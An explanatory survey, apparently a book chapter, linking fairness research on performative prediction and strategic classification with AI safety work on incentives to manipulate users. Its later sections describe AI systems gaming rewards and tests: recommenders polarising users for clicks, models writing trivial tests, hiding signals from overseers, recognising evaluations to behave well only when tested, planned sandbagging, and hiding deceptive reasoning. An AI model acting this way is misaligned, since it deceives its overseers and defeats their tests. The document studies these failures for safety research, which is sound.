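People can also stop using a system that works badly for them. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, give an example in which a service makes a single prediction for all its users. The right answer is 1 for 70% of them and 0 for the other 30%. The best single prediction is 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09 for the larger group and 0.49 for the smaller one. Each round, the larger group's share grows by a tenth of the difference in errors, and the service retrains on its new mix of users. The share rises from 70% to 74%, then to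 79%, 85%, 91% and more than 99%.

Meanwhile, the service's average error falls from 0.21 to almost zero because the people it served badly have left. Retraining has led to a performatively stable model, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would see steady progress.

Jin and colleagues show that two common remedies for unfairness can prevent retraining from converging. One penalises the difference in errors between groups, and the other gives more weight to the group with the larger error. The paper proposes alternatives that reduce unfairness and still converge. It also criticises earlier work for requiring a fully known causal model of how the population responds. Its own guarantees don't require such a model, but they do require the response to be weak and gradual.

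### Promotion and relegation

Following people over time can also change whether honest effort is worthwhile. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), a person faces a series of increasingly hard tests. Passing moves them up a level, failing moves them down, and higher levels bring higher rewards. A lender might similarly start customers on a small credit limit and adjust it as it learns more about them.

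At each step, people can really improve, at a cost of $c^+$ per point, or fake it at a lower cost of $c^-$. In a single test, they would always fake it. But a real improvement partly lasts. If a fraction $\gamma$ of it remains at the next step, and people value a benefit at the next step at $\beta$ times the same benefit now, the effective cost of improving is

$$(1-\beta\gamma)\,c^+$$

Suppose improving costs 2 per point and faking costs 1, with $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.9$. A point of real improvement saves 0.8 points of work next time, which is worth $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 2 = 1.44$ today. The effective cost of improving is therefore $2 - 1.44 = 0.56$, which is less than the cost of faking. If it were higher than the cost of faking, no series of tests would get people to improve.

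The tests also have to be the right difficulty. Huang and colleagues assume that reaching a higher level itself makes people more capable, for instance because good students get more attention from teachers. People can rely on this boost and fake the rest if a test is too easy, and they fake it or give up if it is too hard. Huang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a well-designed series of tests can bring people to any level through honest effort alone. Their companion paper, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), notes that a badly designed series lets completely unqualified people reach very high levels.

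The result concerns individuals, but it has consequences for groups. People who urgently need money may care much less about future rewards. With $\beta = 0.5$, the effective cost of improving rises to 1.2, so these tests can't induce them to improve. A subsidy that lowers the cost of real improvement from 2 to 1.5 would bring the effective cost down to 0.9, below the cost of faking. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making, when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) uses a different long-run model and likewise finds that subsidising people's investment in their qualifications leads to better outcomes for the disadvantaged group.

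## The system's own incentive to change its data

Training can lead a prediction system to sacrifice accuracy now for greater accuracy later, much as people who expect to face another test may work now for a later reward. Suppose a news site judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts what readers will click. The recommender might show articles that make it less accurate this week but leave it with more predictable readers next month. Safety researchers study when training produces such behaviour without anyone asking for it.

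The recommender would then cause an auto-induced distributional shift, either by driving some readers away or by changing the interests of those who stay. A system can cause such a shift without having learned to do so. In Jin and colleagues' example, the service lost the users it predicted badly only as a by-product of ordinary retraining. The safety question is whether a system changes people because doing so raises its score.

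### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues use three terms to keep this question apart from two others:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's score.
- It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- A learner *pursues* it by actually behaving that way.

For example, any model would score better on its test set if it had memorised the answers, so an incentive to memorise them exists. Developers hide this incentive by keeping the test set out of the training data.

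Developers can also hide an incentive without knowing it. If training adjusts a recommender after each click based only on that click, it doesn't account for how today's article affects next month's readership. The incentive to drive away unpredictable readers is present but hidden. A developer might then add a second stage of training that compares several recommenders over a longer period and keeps the most accurate. Although the measure of success is still accuracy, this stage could favour recommenders that have made their readers easier to predict.

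### Two tests with a forbidden shortcut

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues built two problems so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Both average 0, so the intended answer is to predict 0 for each. However, a prediction above 0.5 for $y_2$ removes all the variation from $y_1$ at the next step:

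$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1), \qquad s_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat y_2 > 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $\sigma^2$ is 1, a learner that always predicts 0 has an average squared error of 1 on each number, or 2 in total. A learner that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for $y_2$ has an error of about 1.25 on $y_2$ and none on $y_1$. Its predictions fit the original data worse by about 0.25, but steering reduces its error by 1.

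The other problem is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table shows its reward in each round.

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect. Unlike in most prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation is the failure here, because it means the agent is giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances.

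Plain training passed both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners trained this way often failed, especially in large populations with short intervals. Each learner still adjusted only to immediate results, and the measure of success was unchanged.

Part of the explanation is that the method compares learners over a longer period. At the end of an interval, a learner that happened to predict above 0.5 has an average error of 1.25, compared with 2 for the others, so the method tends to copy it. But agents also cooperated when the method compared them after every round.

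Krueger and colleagues explain this with five agents that all cooperate and get 0, until one switches to defecting. It gets 0.5, and a copy of it replaces another agent. In the next round the copy gets 0.5, but the original gets −0.5 because its earlier defection now lowers its reward. A round later both defectors get −0.5, and copies of the cooperators start to replace them. Defecting always raises an agent's immediate reward, but it doesn't spread, because agents that defect now have usually defected before.

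The researchers then tested an algorithm that can exploit this correlation without a population. *Q-learning* keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. An agent that mostly repeats its last move usually gets a reward of 0 for cooperating after it cooperated and −0.5 for defecting after it defected, so cooperating can look as good as defecting. The agent settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers had arranged its starting conditions. Otherwise it always learned to defect, so Q-learning seems to produce this failure much less reliably than population-based training does.

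### Moving learners between worlds

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. With $N$ learners and $N$ copies, learner $i$ spends step $t$ in copy $(i + t) \bmod N$. A learner that cooperates gives up 0.5 and moves to another copy, and the next learner to arrive gets the benefit of 1. Since population-based training keeps the learners that do better than their rivals, cooperating now puts a learner at a disadvantage.

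Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to almost the level of plain training in both tests. The main exception was a population of 10 agents that the method compared after every round. Those agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation. Krueger and colleagues modelled a news site with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article, where a small neural network chose the top story. They assumed that readers become more interested in any topic they are shown, and that readers who like the top story visit more often. Any recommender would therefore change its readers, and the experiment tested whether population-based training would make the changes larger.

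Recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate sooner, and both the mix of readers and their interests changed faster. To check whether the extra change came simply from better predictions, the researchers also compared recommenders at equal levels of accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, population-based training led to less change than plain training, and above 60% it led to more. They concluded that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the incentive. The comparison is imperfect because a recommender's accuracy depends partly on how much its readers have already changed. The results also held only when the mix of readers changed faster than their interests.

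Context swapping did little to reduce the shift because the copies of the site began with identical readers, who then changed differently in each copy. A choice that suited one copy could therefore be wrong for the next. In the two small tests, by contrast, every copy had the same best choice throughout.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and found that swapping eventually made readers' interests change more than they would have without it. Swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced the change, but training on varied readers later made the recommenders more accurate, and the change then grew. Each recommender also returns to the same copy after a full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

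### Finding the incentive in a graph

These tests can reveal an incentive only after someone has trained a system. Everitt and colleagues look for it beforehand, in a *causal influence diagram*. This is a causal graph with added nodes for an agent's decisions and its utility, the quantity it is trained to maximise. The diagram for their recommender, whose utility is the number of clicks, has these arrows:

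- posts → clicks
- posts → the user's later opinion → clicks
- the user's original opinion → the user's later opinion

The designers want the system to show posts that match the user's interests, not to change her opinions so that she clicks more.

An *instrumental control incentive* is an agent's incentive to influence a variable because doing so raises its utility. Formally, there is one on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

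$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\, U_{X_d} \mid \text{pa}^D \,\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\, U \mid \text{pa}^D \,\right]$$

Here $\text{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes when it decides, and $U$ is the utility from its actual decision. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if $X$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$, with the actual decision unchanged.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose political posts polarise a moderate user, while apolitical posts leave her as she was. She clicks this often:

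| | If she is moderate | If she is polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 5 | 8 |
| Apolitical posts | 6 | 6 |

The best policy is to show political posts, which polarise her and get 8 clicks. If she saw the same posts but had the opinion that apolitical posts would have given her, she would click only 5 times. The two numbers differ, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on her opinion.

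Everitt and colleagues proved that the graph alone can be enough to rule out such an incentive. A graph allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. The user's later opinion meets this condition because it lies on a chain from posts to clicks, but her original opinion doesn't, since no post can change it.

The criterion is more informative when the graph has no chain, because then there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. If there is a chain, some numbers would create an incentive, but the real ones might not. The graph also doesn't show how large an incentive is, so one worth three clicks looks the same as one worth a hundredth of a click.

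### Rewarding clicks that the old opinion predicts

The designers can stop the user's later opinions from affecting the reward, even though they can't stop posts from affecting those opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict clicks from the user's original opinion, and rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. In the example, the reward is now 5 for political posts and 6 for apolitical posts, so the system shows apolitical posts and the site gets two fewer real clicks.

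This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. If its training data came from people who had just scrolled through a long run of political posts, it might predict 8 clicks for political posts, and the old incentive would return. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how many clicks each post gets when users see it on its own.

Even a perfect prediction model doesn't protect the user's opinion. If she would click on political posts 7 times while still moderate, the redesigned system would show them because 7 is more than 6, and she would become polarised anyway. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, adds that one variable can act as a proxy for another. For instance, a system with a permitted incentive to keep people on the site for longer might choose the same posts as one with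 an incentive to polarise them.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalise the redesign. They call part of the world, such as people's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. They train an agent on a *path-specific objective*, which counts only the effects of its actions on the reward that don't run through the delicate part. The simplest way to do this is to use the original opinion. A designer can also estimate how opinions would have developed under a harmless default, such as random recommendations.

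In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them. The path-specific objective calculates rewards as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. But if the person has already fallen in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

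This agent has no incentive to keep people out of the river either. Krueger and colleagues think this indifference is often right when a system can influence people's opinions, because a system with an incentive to preserve those opinions would also resist changes that come from good arguments and evidence.

In the simulated news site, path-specific objectives slowed but didn't stop the change in readers' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed interests somewhat, because the simulated readers grow fonder of whatever they see. An accurate recommender speeds up the change by showing the same topics repeatedly, whether or not its objective rewards changing readers' interests.

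Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because many sources already influence people. But they describe a case where beliefs are not stable, in which the articles that most interest a user also happen to radicalise her.

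A frozen opinion also goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine a user who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons. A system that relies on her old preferences would keep showing her few political posts. Updating the preferences from her recent clicks would fix that, but those clicks partly reflect the posts she has seen, so posts would again affect the reward through her opinion. The designer would have to separate changes that the system caused from those that would have happened anyway, which is still an unsolved problem.

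### Do systems pursue the incentives they have?

The graphical criterion describes optimal agents, but real systems may be far from optimal. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore distinguish *learnable* tampering with users, where an incentive exists, from *exploited* tampering. A recommender exploits tampering if, in some situation, it chooses differently than it would have if it had learned in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

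They trained a recommender by Q-learning to show simulated users 30 political articles each. Unlike the short-sighted agent in the prisoner's dilemma, it took future rewards into account. They assumed, based on studies of social media, that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%. With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their leanings and the next quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles. It then showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on because of the polarisation it had caused.

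A recommender can get more clicks by changing a user's preferences. One simulated user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. If her preferences stayed the same, thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles (an invented figure) were enough to raise her chance of clicking on a right-wing article to its limit of 75%, the recommender would get 0.8 clicks from those eight and 16.5 from the remaining 22, for a total of 17.3.

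The simulation shows that standard training can find such a strategy where one exists. It is weaker evidence about real platforms, because the researchers built the backlash effect into their simulated users and chose a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy. The larger versions that platforms might use have no such guarantee.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on tasks where they could influence their own later scores. In one task, a model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward first for writing correct tests, even trivial ones, and then for each test its code passed. The graph has a chain from the choice of tests to the later reward for code, so a model trained on the total reward has an incentive to write easy tests.

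The method that gives the paper its name breaks this chain by training each action only on its immediate reward. That reward can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for later steps, but the overseer must not base this judgement on what actually happens next. The paper describes the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks as a special case.

Ordinary training led the model to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its code passed these tests but did badly on a separate set of good ones. A version trained without the incentive to write trivial tests earned less reward but wrote better code, even though both versions received exactly the same feedback. Both tried writing trivial tests during training, but only the version with the incentive learned to do it.

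In another task, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, so that it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Cutting the chain, so that the summary's score no longer depended on the decision, prevented this. But the hidden signals returned when the researchers scored each summary by having a frozen model make the loan decision from it and checking the result, because the score again depended on the summary's consequences.

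These experiments support the graphical account better than the recommender simulations do, because the same model with the same feedback behaved differently when only the incentive changed. The experiments are still artificial, though. In the programming task, for example, the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. The method also leaves the model with an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step, and a model trained this way might still manipulate its later scores because of habits it acquired elsewhere in training.

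The graph doesn't show how well the approach will work with imperfect overseers. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied the paper's third task, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the original results, neural-network agents cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training. With the chain cut and a perfect overseer, they never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best run with a learned overseer, the agent never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training. The lack of cheating is therefore weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task may not have had much chance to learn to cheat.

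More general tests also suggest that a model may not pursue every incentive it could. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that most don't fully use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given. But those models are now well behind the best ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the lack of a goal. If so, an incentive that a weak system ignores could still matter for a stronger one, as the 60% threshold in the news simulation also suggests.

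### The graph has to be right

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires designers to know the causal graph, but they point out that many of its arrows follow from the designers' own choices. A company knows, for instance, whether it calculates the reward from real clicks or predicted ones, though it knows less about how posts affect opinions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans show that a designer could easily miss the important causal chain. A recommender's own records contain recent clicks, recommendations and rewards. In a graph with only these variables, every causal chain from a recommendation to a reward runs through recorded clicks. The recommender is supposed to influence those clicks, so the designer would see no problem.

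But suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The graph therefore needs a node for each user's hidden interests. Adding this node creates the unwanted chain, because recommendations can affect those interests, which affect later clicks.

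Leaving out a variable like this is dangerous because the designers may conclude from the graph that the recommender has no incentive to change users' interests. The recommender doesn't need the graph to learn by trial and error that certain recommendations lead to more clicks later.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt list finding the causal graph as an open problem for their method. It is often unclear how to divide the world into variables, and beliefs are hard to observe. Deciding which variables are delicate is an ethical choice. Even with the right graph, experiments generally can't measure path-specific effects over more than one step, so designers need a simulation or extra assumptions.

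AI agents can now help to draft causal graphs, but *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that an arrow proposed by an agent isn't evidence that the causal link exists. The evidence has to come from data, explicit assumptions, formal methods and expert judgement. The language-model experiments avoided this difficulty because the researchers had built the environments and knew every route from an action to a reward. The experiments tested whether models follow a known incentive, so they don't show whether designers can find one they don't already know about.

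## Whether fairness and safety researchers study the same causal problem

Fairness and safety researchers might be studying the same causal problem, since both study causal chains that begin with a system's effect on people. A recommender gains from changing its users only if its choices affect them and those effects influence its reward. Similarly, a lender's rule helps borrowers only if it affects them and those effects influence repayment.

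### One graph, two questions

A single causal graph can hold both chains:

- deployed rule → people's response
- people's response → their features
- their features → true outcome
- their features and the true outcome → the system's score
- deployed rule → the system's score

The response includes things that happen to people against their will, such as running short of money because of a high interest rate. The features include facts that nobody records. The system's score is the measure its developers judge it by, such as accuracy or clicks. The graph combines elements that Miller and colleagues and Everitt and colleagues drew separately.

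Let $r(f)$ be how people respond to a rule $f$, and $r_0$ what they would do without it. If $Y_r$ is the outcome under response $r$, and $S_{f,r}$ is the system's score under rule $f$ and response $r$, then

$$\text{effect on people} = \mathbb{E}\left[Y_{r(f)} - Y_{r_0}\right], \qquad \text{gain to the system} = \mathbb{E}\left[S_{f,\,r(f)} - S_{f,\,r_0}\right]$$

Fairness researchers ask how the rule affects people, often separately for each group. Averaged over everyone, this effect is the improvement $I(f)$ that Miller and colleagues define. Safety researchers ask how much the system gains from the rule's effect on people. Both terms of that gain use the same rule, which leaves out the rule's direct effect on the score through how well it fits people, since nobody objects to a system that scores well that way. Everitt and colleagues note that their instrumental control incentive corresponds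 to a *natural indirect effect*, the part of a cause's effect that passes through one particular variable.

The two quantities can differ. Suppose a bank has 100 borrowers, 50 of whom would repay if no forecast affected them, and a system makes the same forecast for everyone. If nobody responded to the forecast, it would be right about 50 people whether it predicted repayment or default.

| Forecast for everyone | Response | Borrowers who repay | Correct forecasts |
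|---|---|---|---|
| Will repay | A low interest rate leaves them money to repay | 70 | 70 |
| Will default | A high interest rate uses up their money | 30 | 70 |
| Will default | The warning leads them to spend less | 70 | 30 |
| Will repay | Their new confidence leads them to borrow more elsewhere | 30 | 30 |

All four combinations of gain or loss for the system and for the people responding to it are possible. The high and low interest rates are equally good for the system's accuracy, but the high rate ruins 20 borrowers and the low rate rescues 20. The warning does as much good as the low rate but makes the system look much worse. We therefore can't infer whether people are better off from whether the system gains from their response, or vice versa.

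### Who cites whom

Some researchers have noticed the connection. Miller and colleagues write that they study the incentives that classification creates for individuals, whereas a 2019 paper by Everitt and co-authors studies the incentives it creates for decision-makers. But the example Miller and colleagues give of a decision-maker's incentive is the choice of which features to use. That incentive concerns the information a system relies on, and a system can have it without influencing anybody.

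Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper, which builds on the 2019 one, treats fairness and safety together. Its fairness example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the example, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects later grades, but gender has no effect on grades. An accurate predictor will use the school, so its prediction for a student could have been different had the student been of another race. Fairness researchers call such a prediction *counterfactually unfair*.

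Everitt and colleagues define a *response incentive* on a variable as one that exists if every optimal policy responds to that variable. They proved that every optimal predictor is counterfactually unfair with respect to race exactly when there is a response incentive on race. The university can remove the incentive by withholding the school from the predictor. In safety work, designers may want a response incentive, for example so that a system responds to its shutdown button.

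This shows that both fields can use the same causal language, but not that they share the problem of feedback, because no student in the example reacts to the predictor. Race affects the prediction in the example, whereas in a feedback loop the prediction affects people's lives.

Safety researchers have also borrowed the framework of performative prediction. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study an *oracle AI*, a proposed system that makes forecasts but doesn't pursue goals of its own. They describe their setting as a special case of performative prediction, and the forecasts they call honest correspond to performatively stable models. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models advisers whose predictions change the probability of an event. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024)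 discusses performative prediction as a risk of oracle AI.

Shavit and colleagues say that performative prediction also includes their setting, in which people adapt to a decision rule and may improve. The same framework therefore covers work in both fairness and safety. This is only weak evidence of a shared problem, since a distribution map can represent almost any way data depend on a model. For example, the framework covers both strategic classification, in which people change their features, and the setting of Oesterheld and colleagues, which has no features.

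A better argument is that two groups arrived at nearly the same quantity. If the system's score is its loss with the sign reversed, the fall in loss attributable to what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering is the gain to the system in the formula above, except that they measure it against the data under the current model, whereas the formula measures it against no response at all. Yet Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2025 survey cites neither Everitt and colleagues nor Krueger and colleagues, and Krueger and colleagues cite no work on strategic classification.

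Several researchers have worked on both fairness and safety. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan co-wrote the paper on the social burden of strategic classification and *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a safety paper, cited by Krueger and colleagues, about systems whose designers have specified the wrong goal. Meena Jagadeesan co-wrote the critique of perfect best response and a 2024 paper on how feedback loops can lead language models to exploit flaws in their objectives. These careers suggest that the skills carry over between the fields. Shared vocabulary is a less reliable sign of overlap. For example, Góis and colleagues use "alignment" to mean that a bank and its customers want the same thing, not that an AI system does what its designers intend.

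### Several decision-makers in one graph

The shared graph treats people's response as something that simply happens. Applicants make decisions too, and a fuller graph would include their choices and what they want. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox, Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to do this with *causal games*, which extend causal influence diagrams to several decision-makers, each with their own decisions and utility.

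In the lending case, the lender would have a decision node for its rule and a utility node for its accuracy. The applicant would have a decision node for how she changes her features and a utility node for the value of a loan minus her costs. Hammond and colleagues then add a node for each player's *decision rule*, the policy that player uses to choose. An arrow between two of these nodes shows that one player's best policy depends on the other's.

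Such dependencies can run both ways, so a game may have several equilibria, and a causal question may have a different answer in each. Suppose an applicant decides whether to pay 1 to build up savings, while a lender decides whether to pay 1 to check them. She gets a loan worth 3 to her only if she saves and the lender checks, and in that case the lender earns 2 before the cost of checking. In one equilibrium, she saves and the lender checks. In another, she doesn't save and the lender doesn't check, because either of them would lose 1 by acting alone.

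Now suppose a charity halves her cost of saving. This makes her better off by 0.5 in the equilibrium where she saves and changes nothing in the one where she doesn't. Hammond and colleagues therefore ask whether an intervention would have a given effect in every equilibrium, or in at least one.

The proposed applications of causal games include incentives, fairness and manipulation, so the games can express the concerns of both fields. But like the grade predictor example, a common language doesn't settle whether the two fields study the same problem. Causal games also need more assumptions than an ordinary causal graph, because the modeller has to specify how each player makes decisions, and people often don't choose exactly the best response.

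### Where the problems come apart

In strategic classification, people choose their best response to a published rule, which stays fixed. In the safety examples, the system optimises instead. Everitt and colleagues give a utility to their recommender but not to their user, whose opinion changes according to a fixed equation.

An applicant who shuffles money between accounts raises her credit score without becoming more reliable. Similarly, a recommender that makes its users predictable raises its accuracy without getting better at its job, which Krueger and colleagues call a form of "cheating". The roles are therefore swapped, with the recommender in the applicant's position and its developers in the lender's. The recommender changes its users to get a better result. Lenders try to hide the rule from applicants, while developers can try to hide the long-term effects of a recommender's choices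 from the recommender.

People can also gain by changing the system. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe users who agree to put a rare signal in their data, such as a hidden watermark in their videos, and to pair it with a label they want the platform to predict. Suppose the signal would otherwise appear in one case in 1,000, and 1% of users take part. A platform that learns the best predictor for its data will then give the chosen label to at least 90% of cases that carry the signal.

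The remedies also differ. Fairness researchers who want people to improve look for rules that make real effort worthwhile, so they work on the links from the rule to the outcome. Safety researchers more often cut the links between people's response and the system's score. In the bank example, they might compare each forecast with what borrowers would have done if the forecast had not affected them. Every forecast in the table would then score 50, and the system would gain nothing from a ruinous interest rate.

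The safety remedy would also remove the penalty for a warning that helps people repay. But the system would no longer take its effects on people into account, so it would not favor the warning over the ruinous rate. The bank would still need to know which is better for borrowers, and fairness research can help decide which effects to aim for.

People's interests also matter morally in a way that a learner's may not. Meeting a stricter standard therefore counts as a burden on an applicant, whereas developers who make a training task harder don't usually count the extra effort as a burden on the model. The argument that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise control would also be much harder to make for a recommender that manipulated its users.

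Fairness and safety researchers therefore study the same causal structure but ask different questions about it. They could share much of the evidence, since an estimate of how borrowers respond to a high interest rate would help answer both questions. But each question needs its own answer, because the effect on people and the gain to the system can have opposite signs.

### When the AI system takes the test

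The comparison with strategic classification is closer when someone tests an AI system before deciding whether to use it. The developer is then like the lender, the test results are like an applicant's features, and safe behaviour in use is like repayment. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to analyse such a case.

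In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never writes insecure code. Customers will then use it 10,000 times. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance the assistant is misaligned, meaning it would prefer to write insecure code once released. An aligned assistant always writes secure code.

Suppose a misaligned assistant writes insecure code at random 1% of the time. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%, so a clean record would reduce even odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But this assumes the assistant behaves the same way whatever is at stake. If it can tell tests from real use, it can write secure code in every test and insecure code afterwards, in which case a clean record is no evidence of whether it is misaligned.

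Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that plans ahead but can't tell the two apart. It has to choose one probability $p$ of writing insecure code, and use it everywhere. If it cares only about how much insecure code it gets into real use, it maximises

$$(1-p)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,p$$

The first factor is its chance of passing, and the second is the expected amount of insecure code it writes after passing. The best choice is $p = 1/1001$, or about 0.1%. The table compares the three cases, with the probability of misalignment after a pass calculated by Bayes' rule.

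| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Insecure programs expected in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at random 1% of the time | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Plans ahead but can't recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Plans ahead and recognises tests | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

With 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, an assistant that can't recognise tests would write only about one insecure program in use, but it would still pass about 37% of the time. The extra tests would make it write insecure code less often, without making it more likely to be caught.

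The last two rows differ because of what an applicant or assistant must give up to game the test. A lender can keep out unqualified applicants by raising its bar because they must give something up for every point they fake. An assistant that recognises tests gives up nothing by behaving well in them, so extra tests don't deter it. If the tests are realistic enough that it can't recognise them, it can pass more of them only by giving up chances to write insecure code when deployed.

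Developers also have an advantage over lenders, because a model may not remember earlier tests. A model that starts each task without memory can't work out from its own past whether the tests have ended, as a student can after passing her final exam.

Clues in the tasks can cancel this advantage. Kovařík and colleagues describe an assistant that sometimes sees proof of whether it is being tested or used for real, and otherwise sees nothing informative. If real use often contains such proof, the assistant can behave well until it sees some, and it will pass however many tests the company runs. If tests often contain such proof instead, a task without it is probably real, and the assistant may risk writing insecure code. The company then has some chance of catching it on a test that contains no proof.

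These models are deliberately simple, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading their results as facts about real systems. They also give examples of AI models that recognised tests. In one, Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, it first planned to give some wrong answers, then noted that the task looked like a test of ethics. It submitted correct answers. This result is hard to interpret because the model might have answered differently if it had not suspected a test.

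### Gaming and improvement without a person

The word "gaming" fits AI systems quite well because it doesn't require an intention to deceive. Kovařík and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers tried to prevent digital organisms from replicating quickly by checking for it in special test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly except during the tests. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) calls nearly the same behavior *reward hacking*, meaning that a system exploits gaps in an evaluation to score highly without meeting the evaluation's real objectives. It adds that developers who fix one form tend to see new forms in whatever they haven't been monitoring.

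Gaming can also be impossible to detect. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that can "pretend", meaning it can serve its own aims in a way the company can't distinguish from good behaviour. A misaligned assistant would then never have a reason to behave properly, and even perfectly realistic tests would not reveal the misalignment.

"Improvement" is harder to apply, because it depends on which quality the developer has in mind. The planning assistant that can't recognise tests would write insecure code every time if it knew that nobody would test it, but the prospect of tests reduces this to about 0.1% of the time. That is a large improvement if the quality is secure code in use, but if the quality is having the right aims, nothing has improved and the assistant is gaming the test.

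The same ambiguity exists for people, but it usually matters less. An applicant who practises only to raise her test score still becomes a better engineer and keeps her skill after she gets the job. The assistant, by contrast, stops behaving well once it can tell that the tests are over.

A person can also improve on her own, whereas a model with fixed parameters usually needs its developer to retrain it. Retraining on failed tests might make the model safer in general, or only better at passing tests. Kovařík and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which a model penalised for showing deceptive reasoning learned to hide the signs but kept the behaviour. A developer has to know whether training changed the cause of the bad behaviour or only the evidence of it to tell this from real improvement.

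## How much causal knowledge is needed and how to get it

Distinguishing real improvement from gaming requires some causal knowledge, but researchers disagree about how much. Perdomo and colleagues work without a causal graph, whereas Miller and colleagues proved that a method that always finds good incentives would also reveal the direction of the arrows in such a graph. There is a similar, more recent theorem about AI agents that must adapt to many kinds of change.

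### What a robust agent must have learned

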